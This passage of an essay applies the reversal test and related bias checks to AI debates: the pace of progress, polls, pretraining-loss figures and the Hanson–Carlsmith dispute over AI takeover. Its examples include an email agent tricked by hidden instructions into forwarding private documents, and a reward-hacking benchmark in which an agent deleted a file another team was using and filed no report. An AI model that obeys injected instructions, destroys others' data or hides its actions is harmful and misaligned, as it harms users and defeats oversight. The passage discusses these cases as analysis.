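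The same warning applies to AI. Suppose a company wants an AI agent to approve payments without a second signature from an employee. The agent is new, but the company could have dropped the second signature at any time. It kept the rule because one person can make a mistake or steal. Anyone who supports the change has to show that this reason no longer applies. Showing that the agent can't be bribed isn't enough if a fraudster can trick it with a false invoice.

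Markets resemble evolution in some ways. Firms copy methods that work, and firms that keep losing money close. If many companies have dropped a safeguard and then gone back to it, that is evidence that it is useful. But markets reward profit, just as evolution rewards reproduction, so a harmful practice can persist when someone other than the firm suffers the harm.

Markets can also get stuck when a change would benefit every company but ruin whichever one made it first. Bostrom and Sandberg describe a similar problem in evolution. A peacock with a modest tail would fail to attract a mate, even if the whole species would be better off with smaller tails. When companies are stuck like this, the absence of a practice is poor evidence against it. For the same reason, the fact that every AI lab is moving fast is poor evidence that this pace suits even the labs.

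Selection has also had much less time to work. Humans had at least 200,000 years to adapt to their ancestral environment, while companies have used capable AI agents for only a few years. However, institutions often record why they made a rule. A tester can read accident reports to learn why an airline requires two pilots.

Markets and institutions are therefore a reasonable substitute for evolution when a deployment would remove an old safeguard, but a poor one when it does something nobody has tried before. They provide hardly any evidence about the best overall pace of AI development.

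### The parity check

Another check is to ask whether the same objection would count against a practice that people already accept, such as schooling or literacy. The philosopher Allen Buchanan argues this way about enhancement. He treats literacy and science as earlier enhancements of human abilities and asks what makes drugs or genetic changes different.

Suppose a critic says that drugs to improve memory are wrong because they give an unfair advantage to people who can afford them. Private tutoring also gives an advantage to children whose parents can pay. To be consistent, the critic must either condemn tutoring too or name a morally important difference between the two, other than that people are used to tutoring. If the critic replies that the drugs may have side effects, that could be a good objection, but it is about safety rather than fairness and needs its own evidence.

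Literacy is a useful comparison for anyone who objects to enhancement because it is unnatural. People did not evolve to read either.

Coffee is a more doubtful example. *Cognitive biases can affect moral intuitions about cognitive enhancement* reports that people at first considered it an unacceptable drug and that some countries banned it. Its later acceptance is weak evidence that today's objections are mistaken, because looking only at practices people still accept leaves out the ones they abandoned. Health authorities have also promoted drugs and diets that later proved harmful, and a critic who called those untested would have been right. A fair test should compare the proposal with abandoned practices as well as accepted ones. If an objection applies equally to coffee and to a drug that injured its users, it is too broad to distinguish a safe proposal from a dangerous one.

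A parent might object to AI tutors because they sometimes teach false things. Textbooks and teachers do this too, so the parent needs to find a difference that justifies objecting only to AI tutors. Perhaps the AI makes more mistakes, or pupils find them harder to notice, or one mistake reaches every school in the country on the same day.

The check also applies to supporters of AI. Someone who wants companies to sell a diagnostic system without trials, because people will die during the delay, should say whether companies could sell untested drugs for the same reason. One answer is that a doctor can overrule the system, but nobody can take back a pill that a patient has swallowed. That answer would pass the check if doctors do catch the system's errors.

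A parity argument can't show which of two conflicting judgments to give up. A person who finds no difference between a new practice and an old one may decide that both are wrong.

### Progress bias

The bioethicist Bjørn Hofmann thinks the debate has paid too much attention to bias against the new. In *Progress bias versus status quo bias in the ethics of emerging science* (2019, in print 2020), he notes that optimism and pessimism about new technology both rest on little evidence. Using human enhancement as a case study, he concludes that status quo bias is at best one of many influences on people's attitudes and may not be a major cause of irrational decisions. Nugawela and Sedera quote this article's words about "fuelling irrational attitudes", but Hofmann was summarising a view he disputes.

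Hofmann groups the various causes of unjustified optimism about technology under the name *progress bias*, and proposes a test to reduce it. In *Biases in bioethics* he classes both progress bias and status quo bias as "imperatives", meaning that people feel they must act in a certain way even when the likely results are poor. In *Limits to human enhancement* he also objects to how supporters of enhancement accuse their opponents of status quo bias. He argues that anyone who says a change will make life better should show that it will, and that calling opponents biased doesn't show this. He is right, so supporters have to give some reason for the change before anyone runs the reversal test.

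A tester can check whether someone prefers something because it is new by changing only its novelty and keeping its effects the same. Suppose someone enthusiastic about a new memory drug learns that it is an old herbal remedy, with exactly the benefits and risks they had expected. If they become less enthusiastic, the drug's novelty was part of its appeal.

A hospital manager who wants to buy an AI system to predict which patients will fall could face a similar question. Suppose a paper checklist from the 1990s would prevent as many falls at the same cost. The manager passes the test if they would be equally happy with the checklist. They also pass if they want the AI system because the hospital will learn something from using it, as long as they can say what the hospital expects to learn and what result would make it go back to paper.

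Experiments reported in *Bias Toward Progress-Oriented Leaders* suggest another question. Participants tended to prefer leaders who pursued progress over those who maintained what already existed, whatever the situation required. They assumed that a leader who pursued progress would also take care of maintenance. When the experimenters stated that the progress-oriented leader was neutral about maintenance, the preference reversed. Expectations about how hard the leaders would work did not explain the preference.

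Enthusiasts for an AI deployment may also assume that progress comes without losing anything, so it is worth asking them what the old arrangement did that nobody has planned to replace. For example, a software company that stops hiring junior programmers because AI can do their work also stops training its future senior programmers. A supporter who has considered this loss and has a plan for it is not making that assumption.

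*The Technology Effect* describes a related tendency to be too optimistic that technology will succeed and warns that this optimism could distort investment decisions and policy on energy and climate. This is compatible with Todd's finding that most forecasters underestimated AI, because someone can underestimate what AI will be able to do and still be too optimistic about whether the results will be good.

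### The conservative challenge

The checks so far treat attachment to what exists as a mistake unless some further reason supports it. In *Rescuing conservatism*, the political philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) instead defends a bias "in favour of retaining what is of value", even when something of greater value could replace it.

*Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement* (Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu, 2013) illustrates the idea with Michelangelo's statue of David. In the example, Michelangelo carved David from a unique material and could destroy it to make an even more beautiful statue of Eve from the same material. Cohen would keep David, because valuing the statue properly means valuing that particular object, not just the amount of beauty it contains. Cohen also thought a thing can matter because of someone's relationship to it. For example, a woman may keep her wedding dress even if she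 could exchange it for a finer one.

Cohen applied this to enhancement. He imagined a genetic change that would eliminate envy, and said he would not want to remove all of humanity's bad features. One reason was that they are part of what makes human beings the particular creatures we cherish.

Nebel shows how Cohen's view affects the reversal test. Someone who has no other reason for rejecting both an increase and a decrease in human intelligence can still say that either change might destroy something valuable, such as an existing way of life. Nebel calls this only a "partial rescue", because the benefits of greater intelligence may still outweigh the loss. If people had always been more intelligent, the same person might have defended that higher level instead. On Cohen's view this is not irrational, because there would then have been different things to preserve.

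The earlier calculation about peaks shows how much this can matter. Suppose that a step of size *d* in either direction also destroys something worth *k*. The range in which both steps make things worse then widens from *d* to

*d* + *k*/*d*

For a step of 1 and a loss of 9, the chance that the present value lies in this range rises from 1% to 10%, so the present value can be worth keeping even if it isn't the best one. But small changes rarely destroy much, so an opponent who relies on a large loss has to explain how a small step would cause it.

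The double reversal test can limit how much weight the loss deserves, because a person who would let intelligence rise once the poison cleared has judged that the benefits outweigh the loss.

The fact that something already exists isn't enough reason to keep it. Nebel imagines a genie who offers to switch British traffic to the right-hand side of the road at no cost. Many people would see no reason to prefer the left just because the British already drive there, since driving on the left isn't valuable in itself.

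A blog post, *Against Conservatism About Value*, objects that Cohen's principle turns status quo bias into a theory. If people want to keep David because of the bias, their wish is poor evidence for the principle. But the objection needs an argument that such attachment is a mistake, because Cohen denies that it is. The principle is most convincing when it concerns people. In the Book of Job, God allows Satan to destroy Job's family and later gives Job ten more children, but hardly anyone would say that this made up for the loss. It is less clear that a statue or an institution deserves similar loyalty.

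Pugh and colleagues suspect that people's reactions to Cohen's examples depend largely on the objects' history. Most people would mind much less if Michelangelo had only just finished Eve and wanted to destroy it to make a better statue. They also point out that Cohen allowed for change. He thought that justice always overrides the conservative bias, and that All Souls, his Oxford college, could change so long as it remained what it was. Pugh and colleagues think that installing plumbing there respected the college's character, but that building a glass tower in the main quad would not.

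A failed reversal test is therefore weaker evidence of bias than it may seem. Before concluding that someone is biased, a tester should ask whether the change would destroy something worth preserving. Someone who opposes machine translation might answer that literary translation is a valuable craft with a long history. To pass this check, they would also have to show that machines would destroy the craft rather than take over routine work, and that the loss outweighs benefits such as letting patients talk to foreign doctors. An office that is attached to software it installed last month would not pass. A conservative can also favour a new technology because it preserves something old, such as AI that a museum uses to restore a damaged painting.

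### Caution from supporters of enhancement

Sometimes the thing to preserve is humanity itself. Pugh and colleagues accept that human nature may have to change if this is the only way for the species to survive. They draw on the work of Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu, two philosophers who argued in 2008 that making people more intelligent could hasten a catastrophe. Neither rejects enhancement in general, and Savulescu is one of its best-known defenders. Their argument has five steps:

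1. Cognitive enhancement would speed up science or its application.
2. Advances in science make biological, nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction easier to build.
3. More people could then obtain such weapons, including small terrorist groups and deranged individuals.
4. It is easier to cause great harm than to do an equal amount of good, so the good that most people do with the new knowledge may not make up for the harm a few could do.
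5. People's moral character would not improve as fast as their knowledge.

They conclude that faster growth of knowledge is undesirable unless an extensive moral enhancement of humanity accompanies it.

Simple arithmetic shows why the number of people in the third step matters. Suppose that anyone able to build such a weapon has a one-in-a-million chance of using it in a given year, and that these chances are independent. If *n* people have the ability, the chance that at least one of them uses it is

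1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ

The risk is about 0.1% a year with a thousand people and about 63% with a million, even though no individual has become more dangerous.

Persson and Savulescu's argument relies on a mechanism, so it would be just as strong if cognitive enhancement were an old and familiar practice. They also don't claim that the present level of intelligence is best, since they would accept a higher level if moral improvement came with it.

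The parity check is harder for Persson and Savulescu to answer, because schools and universities also speed up science. They can reply that education does add to the danger, and that drugs and genetic changes would make it worse by adding to education's already powerful effect. This reply is consistent, but it makes the case against enhancement depend on how much enhancement would speed up science.

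Critics question other steps. Some think that cognitive and moral abilities overlap, so people who became more intelligent would also become better at moral reasoning. Others object that delaying cognitive enhancement would also delay the cures it might bring. The fourth step is also open to doubt, because the knowledge that helps someone design a dangerous virus may help others develop a vaccine. Whether attackers or defenders would gain more probably depends on the weapon. For a virus, it would depend partly on whether researchers could develop a vaccine and factories could produce enough of it before the virus spread.

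## Choosing the parameter and the baseline for an AI argument

Persson and Savulescu object to the speed at which knowledge grows rather than to any particular level of it. Arguments about AI also concern different quantities, and the reversal test can clear someone of status quo bias on one quantity while raising suspicion of it on another. Before starting, a tester therefore has to choose the parameter and the *baseline*, the state or course of events against which the tester judges a change.

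### Four parameters

People who argue about slowing AI down may have at least four parameters in mind. In the table, the forward question is about raising the parameter and the reversed question is about lowering it. Someone who answers no to both is defending the status quo listed in the last column.

| Parameter | Forward question | Reversed question | Status quo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace of AI progress | Would slightly faster progress be good? | Would slightly slower progress be good? | The present speed |
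| Date at which somebody launches superintelligence | Would a slightly later launch be good? | Would a slightly earlier launch be good? | The date that present trends would produce |
| Highest capability allowed | Would it be good to allow models slightly more capable than today's best? | Would it be good to allow only models slightly less capable than today's best? | Today's best models |
| Share of a task given to AI | Should AI read more of a hospital's scans? | Should AI read fewer of them? | The present division of work |

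A radiologist might want AI to read exactly as many scans as it does now and still want AI research to go faster. Surveys sometimes separate such parameters too. For example, *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) treats slowing development as a softer policy than banning advanced AI. Someone who supports only the softer policy may be happy for very capable systems to exist, as long as they arrive later.

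The launch date differs from the other three parameters because nobody can observe its present value. It is a forecast, so two people who agree that 2045 would be ideal may disagree about whether reaching that date would take a delay. Bostrom has since modelled which launch date would be best. If superintelligence is a distance *D* from today's models on some scale of capability, and models advance by *r* points a year, the launch is

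T = *D*/*r*

years away. With *D* at 100 and *r* at 10, that is ten years. A pause of one year, followed by a return to the old pace, cuts the pace from 10 to zero for that year, which is a drastic change. But it moves the launch only from ten years away to eleven. The reversal test is less conclusive for large changes, so a tester may learn more about someone's view of a short pause by asking about the date. The reversed question would then be whether a launch in nine years would be good.

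Many proposals to limit capability are conditional. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that labs adopt "common limits" and not go past each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Someone who supports this thinks the best level of capability depends on how well people can supervise the systems. They aren't claiming that today's level is best, so a tester should ask them what would justify raising the limit.

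*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) suggests surveying experts in the United States and China about the main risks and the best ways to address them, as a step towards agreeing when development could continue. According to the paper, such a survey would probably produce many contradictory answers at present.

The share of a task given to AI is usually the easiest parameter to test, because a hospital, for example, can measure it and change it by small steps in either direction. This share can stay low while capability rises, and in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan disagree about how reassuring that is. Narayanan expects companies to hand over their work gradually, over decades, whatever happens inside the AI labs. Cotra worries about AI research in particular, because a lab could hand most of it to AI within a few years while people outside noticed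 little change. A tester should therefore name the task, since someone may reasonably give different answers about AI research and about booking flights.

### When the present is a course of events

Without intervention, the average intelligence of humanity would stay roughly where it is. So in that debate, the parameter's present value is also the result of doing nothing, until Bostrom and Ord add the poison. In the AI dispute, the two differ from the start, because companies will keep building more capable models unless somebody stops them.

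Let *C* be the capability of today's best models and *r* the pace at which it rises. After *t* years at a constant pace, capability will be

C(*t*) = *C* + *rt*

No policy can keep both capability at *C* and the pace at *r*, because a pause cuts the pace to zero and carrying on raises capability above *C*. Each side can therefore accuse the other of wanting change.

One simple argument for a pause is that companies should stop training more capable AI models for two years because new models arrive before schools, courts and employers have adjusted to the previous ones.

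Suppose the tester first takes today's level of capability as the baseline. The supporter of the pause thinks more capable models would make things worse for now. The tester asks whether it would be good to withdraw the newest models and go back to last year's. Many supporters would say no, because people already rely on the newest ones. These supporters have rejected a change in both directions, which gives the tester some reason to suspect status quo bias. An opponent of the pause who wants capability to rise passes the test easily.

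Now suppose the tester takes today's pace as the baseline. The supporter wants a slower pace, so they pass. The opponent thinks a slower pace would be bad, so the tester asks whether a faster one would be good, perhaps with governments paying for extra data centres. An opponent who says yes also passes. But an opponent who says the labs are already going at about the right speed has rejected both changes, so the tester now suspects the opponent of status quo bias instead of the supporter.

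Either person may have a good answer. The supporter could say that withdrawing models would impose a transition cost, because schools and employers would have to adjust again, and that the best level of capability will rise as people adapt. The supporter should then say how to tell when people have adapted enough. The opponent could say that a faster pace would leave too little time to test each model, while a slower one would delay new medicines. The opponent would still have to explain why these considerations balance at today's speed.

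Zuckerberg and Huang, who opposed a coordinated slowdown, could also reject a coordinated acceleration by arguing that each lab should set its own pace. They would then be defending how the pace is set, regardless of the resulting speed.

Bostrom and Ord discuss a gradual trend in a footnote about height. They think it extremely implausible that the inconvenience of a taller population could justify the medical risks and costs of halting the increase. Their default is a rising trend, and they count the drawbacks of interfering with it. Their judgment about height doesn't transfer to AI, where the trend might do far more harm than an increase in height. But an advocate of an AI pause still has to count the drawbacks of enforcing it as well as the lost progress.

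Today's pace of AI progress may not continue even if everyone leaves things alone. Tom Davidson (2026) reports in *Updates from METR report* that AI already speeds up AI research much more than he had expected. More capable models do more research, which leads to still more capable models. If this feedback is strong enough, the pace will keep rising even without more computing power. Davidson thinks recent evidence makes this moderately more likely.

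If Davidson is right, there are three possible baselines: the present level, the present pace and an accelerating course. Someone who likes today's pace would then have to support some kind of brake to keep it. That would put them closer to Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, than to someone who wants no interference. Kaplan (2026) argues in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that labs must avoid "recursive self-improvement without human oversight".

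### Choosing a baseline fairly

A tester who picks the baseline after hearing the answers can cast suspicion of status quo bias on almost anyone who doesn't want change in every respect. It is fairer to take the parameter and the baseline from the reason the person gives.

Cotra, for example, asks Narayanan to imagine a trial in which random high-school students learn from an AI how to make smallpox. The danger comes mainly from what the model can do, so the natural parameter is the highest capability allowed. Narayanan would prefer to tighten other controls, such as screening the materials needed to make a virus, but could accept some version of a pause if the evidence were compelling and attackers couldn't switch to openly available models. Here Narayanan doesn't treat today's capability as ideal, and describes a result that would change his mind.

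The complaint that schools can't keep up with AI is about pace. Someone who makes it should have little objection to the same models arriving ten years later, after schools had adjusted. If they would object just as strongly then, pace is not their real reason.

A tester can sometimes avoid choosing a baseline. Bostrom and Ord suggest that, when several policies are available, one could in principle run the reversal test on each pair. A tester could ask whether governments should require more or less outside testing before each release, assuming the labs carry on. Someone who rejects both should explain why the present amount is best. Supporters and opponents of a pause can both answer the question without first agreeing on whether a pause would depart from the status quo.

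### What polls on the pace of AI show

Polls that ask whether AI should go faster or slower supply rough reversal data, because respondents consider both directions at once.

In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues, and reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The team asked respondents which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them "most optimistic for humanity's future", assuming that any change in the rate would affect all projects equally.

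| Answer | Share of researchers |
|---|---|
| Much faster | 15.6% |
| Somewhat faster | 22.8% |
| Current speed | 26.9% |
| Somewhat slower | 29.9% |
| Much slower | 4.8% |

Altogether, 34.7% wanted slower progress and 38.4% wanted faster. Only 15% of the researchers invited took part in the survey, so those who answered may not be typical.

The American public leans much more clearly towards slower progress. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a September 24–28 poll that asked 2,140 adults about the speed of AI development in the United States, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. According to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), 64% said "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) chose "too fast".

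The researchers could set aside the worry that a slowdown would give the lead to a less careful rival, because in their question every project would slow down equally. A member of the public might think that AI is developing too fast and still agree with President Trump, who opposes slowing down because he fears China would gain an advantage. So the 64% do not all support an American pause.

People who answer "too fast" or "too slow" pass the reversal test for pace, because they want the pace to change. They make up 72% of the public sample and 73% of the researchers. Passing doesn't show that their reasons are good. Someone who dislikes AI only because it is unfamiliar would also say it is developing too fast, and so might someone who wants to keep today's level of capability for no particular reason.

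Some respondents may be thinking of another parameter. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that the biggest worry was losing jobs to AI, and described self-driving trucks running up and down the interstate all day and night. This worry is mostly about the share of driving given to AI. A slower pace would postpone losing the job, but a law requiring a human driver would address the worry more directly.

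People who choose the middle answer, "about right", still have to explain why they would reject a change in either direction. Their answer shows that they prefer the present pace to the alternatives on offer, or at least have no clear objection to it. They may not think this pace is exactly the best, because "about right" can cover a wide range of speeds. They may also have reasons they didn't give, since neither poll asked for any. Some may expect AI to keep advancing whatever anyone does. Kelly Opp, a 62-year-old in Albuquerque, told Ortutay and Sanders that AI would continue to progress and that "the speed doesn't really bother me".

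Samuelson and Zeckhauser's formula roughly estimates how much status quo bias might add to the middle answer's share. If it applied to questions about the pace of AI, a middle answer that drew 27% of responses would draw only about 12% under neutral framing. It may not apply, because they derived it mainly from business students' answers to different questions.

A pollster could test for status quo bias by describing several speeds of AI development to two groups and telling only one group which speed is current. If the current speed were much more popular with the group that knew, status quo bias would be a likely explanation, although some people might take the fact that it is current as a sign that it is manageable.

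### The moving-baseline check

Someone who chooses the "current speed" today may be approving of a different pace from a researcher who gave the same answer in 2023. The *moving-baseline check* tests whether a person's idea of the right pace changes to match the actual pace.

1. Find out what the person said about the pace of AI at an earlier date.
2. Measure the pace then and now in the same way.
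3. If the pace has changed a lot but the answer has not, ask what else has changed.

One possible measure is *pretraining loss*. Labs first train a language model to predict text, and its loss on text it has not seen is lower when its predictions are better. The usual formula is

L = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ

where *N* is the number of pieces of text and *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the piece that actually came next. A model that always gave the right piece a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69.

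Pachocki published the loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of the company's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, Jean-Stanislas Denain and Tom Cunningham of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, analysed the figures for 13 models. They fitted one straight line to the figures up to February 2026 and another from then on. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year along the first line and 0.156 a year along the second, which is 7.1 times as fast. By the formula, the probability that a model typically gives to the right piece of text rose by about 2% a year before the break and 17% a year after it.

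Suppose a commentator wrote in 2025 that AI was advancing at about the right speed, and writes the same today. If loss is a fair measure, the commentator has approved of two speeds that differ by a factor of seven. They might say that labs have become much better at monitoring their models, so it is now safe to go faster. They might admit that the old pace was too slow. Or they might accept a very wide range of speeds, in which case they should also accept a slowdown that stays within it. If they can't give any explanation like these, status quo bias may be why they approve of the current pace.

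The commentator could also deny that AI progress as a whole has sped up sevenfold, and good evidence supports this reply. Pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which models learn skills such as solving problems and writing code. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), pretraining changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from later stages of training. METR's first line therefore makes progress in those years look much slower than it was.

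For the same reason, a limit on loss only partly limits capability. Lorica notes Anthropic's concern that such a limit would give labs an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems.

The break in the loss figures may also have a less dramatic explanation. According to gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up. Three years at the slower rate would lower loss by 0.066, and nine months at the faster rate by 0.117. Over the whole period, that averages about 0.049 a year, a little over twice the slower rate. Toby Ord, co-author of the reversal test, has suggested that the shape of the curve may be a measurement artifact. Don't Worry About the Vase expresses doubt about this but notes that OpenAI used only a small amount of test data.

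The change in pace also appears at different times on other measures. Epoch AI found that progress accelerated when reasoning models arrived, but not on an index built from tests that give a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. On Epoch AI's broader capabilities index, the best available models began improving about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024. The blogger nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that this was really an acceleration at OpenAI, and that progress at Anthropic sped up by a similar amount in late 2025. "The current pace" therefore depends on the lab as well as the measure.

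The tester and the commentator should agree on a measure before comparing the two dates. If they choose the capabilities index, a commentator who was content with the pace in both early 2024 and 2025 has to explain a doubling, which is much easier than explaining a sevenfold increase.

The two polls can't show how many people would fail this check, because they questioned different groups. AP-NORC draws its samples from a standing panel, so it could ask the same people the same question again. It would also need to ask how fast they thought OpenAI's models were improving. Few respondents to the September poll can have known, since OpenAI published its loss figures two months later.

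A version of the check also applies to people who want the pace to change. Someone who called AI too fast in 2024 and calls it too fast now is consistent, since the pace has increased. But if a slowdown brought the pace back to a speed they had once called acceptable and they still wanted it lower, they would have to say what had changed, perhaps that models had become dangerous enough for each further step to need more testing. Someone who thinks AI is too slow should be able to name a speed that would be fast enough. If they would want more at any speed, progress bias is a possible explanation.

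## Separating a causal mechanism from unfamiliarity

The reversal test can show which way a person wants a parameter to move, but not whether they want this because of a danger or only because the alternative is unfamiliar. The *paired-case test* checks whether the person's judgment changes with the mechanism or with familiarity. It compares cases that share a mechanism but differ in familiarity, and cases that are equally new but differ in mechanism.

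### How to run the paired-case test

Take the AI agent that handles customers' email, and a customer who objects that an attacker could trick it with hidden instructions.

1. Write the argument as a causal chain. Here the links are the attacker's message, the agent's mistake about who wrote the instructions, and its forwarding of private documents without asking anyone.
2. Mark the links that mention newness. This chain has none. If the customer had added that nobody has ever trusted a machine with private letters, the tester would mark that link.
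3. Build a *familiarity pair*, which is two cases with the same mechanism, only one of them familiar. The tester could compare the agent with a gullible secretary who can open the same documents and falls for the same trick equally often.
4. Build a *mechanism pair*, which is two equally new cases, only one of which has the mechanism. The tester could compare the agent with another new one that drafts replies but can't send anything until the customer approves it.
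5. Ask how much each case worries the customer, and see which difference changes the answer.
6. Ask what evidence would lower the concern, and agree on it before looking. Here it could be a trial in which the agent ignores a thousand planted messages.

Suppose the customer rates each worry from 0 to 10. Subtracting the secretary's rating from the original agent's gives roughly what unfamiliarity adds to the worry, and subtracting the rating for the agent that only drafts gives roughly what the mechanism adds. If the original agent gets 8, the secretary 7 and the drafting agent 2, unfamiliarity adds 1 and the mechanism adds 6, so this customer mostly fears the mechanism. If the secretary gets 2 and the drafting agent 7, unfamiliarity adds 6 and the mechanism adds 1, which suggests novelty aversion. Many people will fall between these two cases.

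A link that mentions newness may still be a good one, but it should be restated as a claim that someone can check. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, finds AI systems "inherently very scary" because something complex is happening inside them that people can "neither fully explain or predict". Doctors used general anaesthetics for more than a century without fully understanding how they work, and patients accepted them because long experience had shown what usually happens. A tester could ask Clark whether he would accept an AI system that was just as mysterious inside but had an equally long record of behaving as expected. If he would, the worry is about prediction, and researchers can measure how well people predict what a model will do.

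### Hanson's comparison with human descendants

The economist Robin Hanson built a familiarity pair in April 2023, when ChatGPT had just made a future full of AI easy to imagine. Many people wanted to pause development until companies could guarantee that AIs would always do what people wanted. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson replied that our own descendants would never meet this standard. He started from three premises:

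1. Human culture is very plastic.
2. Cultures have changed greatly over the last 100,000 years, at rates that roughly followed the pace of technological and economic change.
3. That pace will probably become more than 50 times faster within the next century or so.

At fifty times the present rate, a decade would bring as much change as five centuries do now. Hanson concludes that our descendants will soon have very different values from ours, and that some of us may live to see them hold more power than we do. Power would then pass to successors with alien values whether or not anyone built AI. If people fear this only when the successors are machines, Hanson suspects they are reacting to strangeness.

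In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023), Robin Hanson calls this "othering", which means treating a group with suspicion or excluding it because it seems different. He had already compared worries about AI with the fear of admitting too many immigrants or giving the young too much freedom to change traditions, in a passage quoted in *Robin Hanson asks why not wait on AI risk*.

A familiarity pair works only if both cases share the mechanism. Hanson admits three differences between the descendants and what his Twitter followers feared most, a single AI that suddenly improves itself and kills everyone. The AI would be a product of "metal and math" rather than of biology and parenting. It would change much faster, which Hanson thinks is implausible. A single AI would also be less likely than a world of AIs to respect the property of the people it had overtaken.

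What an AI is made of may matter only because it is unfamiliar, but speed and concentrated power affect what would happen to people. A tester can separate these factors by asking people to compare two imagined cases. In the first, the members of a human family become far more capable than everyone else within a few years and answer to nobody. In the second, thousands of AIs improve slowly, belong to competing firms and obey the same laws as everyone else. Someone who fears the family more is responding to speed and power, while someone who fears the AIs more, even after accepting every detail of the story, fits Hanson's description much better.

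One of Hanson's readers objected that they and many of their friends welcome new technology in general but think superhuman AI could end the human race. If this is accurate, they have already passed a mechanism pair, because they judge equally new technologies differently. But the same reader also called AI unlike any challenge humanity has faced, which is a link to mark because it appeals to unfamiliarity. They then compared AI to an invasion by superintelligent aliens. That comparison can't show whether the fear comes from the mechanism or from unfamiliarity, since the aliens would be at least as unfamiliar as the AI. Another reader pointed out that Hanson's list of differences does not highlight the death of all humans.

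Hanson had partly anticipated this. He argues that anyone who assumes AIs will be far less aligned with us must also believe that human descendants are far less likely than AIs to kill earlier generations, and he asks readers how sure they are of that.

### Carlsmith's reply

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith breaks Hanson's accusation into three steps:

1. People who worry about AI fear future AIs more than future humans because they think AIs are more likely to kill everyone, overthrow governments and violate property rights, and more likely to have values that would leave the future almost worthless.
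2. Neither belief is true.
3. So the extra fear is arbitrary favouritism towards their own group.

Carlsmith says step 2 is "where the action is". If AIs are in fact more likely to kill people, fearing them more is no more prejudiced than fearing a neighbour who likes murder.

Hanson defends step 2 partly by arguing that AIs will resemble us. He says companies will design them to fill jobs that humans do now, and laws and social pressure will restrain them as they restrain people. Carlsmith finds this under-argued. A model could do a person's job well without having anything like that person's values, and laws that protect people from violence may stop working once AIs hold most of the hard power.

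Hanson also argues that future humans will be less like us than we expect. Carlsmith doubts that the ancient Greeks would be so horrified by modern values if they had time to reflect. Aristotle might come to agree that slavery is wrong, for instance. But if Hanson is right, and future humans will build a world that we would find worthless even on reflection, then anyone who cares about the future has a reason to influence human values too, and no reason to relax about AI. Like any parity argument, Hanson's comparison doesn't settle which of the two judgments to give up. Still, Carlsmith is uncomfortable with controlling what future people value, and he agrees with Hanson that the wish to control AIs should cause some of the same discomfort.

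So the dispute depends on whether AIs are in fact more likely than human descendants to kill or dispossess the people alive at the time, or to create a future without value. Hanson's diagnosis of prejudice is correct only if they aren't.

A reader of Carlsmith's essay raised the further factual question of whether AIs would act together. The reader argued that clever people could probably defeat everyone else in a fight, but never unite to do so because they don't think of themselves as a side. The reader expects the same of AIs. Another reader replied that if the AIs weren't reliably aligned, the result might look much the same to humans even if they didn't act together.

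*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) compares another pair of cases and runs into the same disputed premise as Hanson. Barnett and his colleagues work at Mechanize, an AI company with a stake in faster progress. They are responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* predicts that superintelligence would kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares seem to favour making humans more intelligent. Barnett and his colleagues argue that anyone who accepts superintelligent humans should also accept superintelligent AIs, if those AIs are morally similar to humans. The argument depends mainly on that condition, which they support by pointing out that the worst behaviour of today's chatbots, such as antisemitic outbursts, is rare and recognisably human. But a human with that much power could also be very dangerous, so someone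 who fears the power itself could reject both superintelligent humans and superintelligent AIs.

### Differences between equally new models

Tests of today's models supply mechanism pairs, though they can't show how a superintelligence would behave. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, includes a benchmark for *reward hacking*, in which an agent cheats on a task instead of doing it properly. Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios and averaged the share of runs in which each one cheated. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a run in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

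| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Gray Swan's reports on Astra and Neon are dated one day apart, and Neon cheated ten times as often. Someone who worries about agents because they cheat should be much more reluctant to give their files to Neon than to Astra. If their worry follows this difference, it is not about newness alone. If they are equally uneasy about both, cheating isn't their real reason. They may be averse to novelty, or they may be worried about a different mechanism, such as losing their job to either model.

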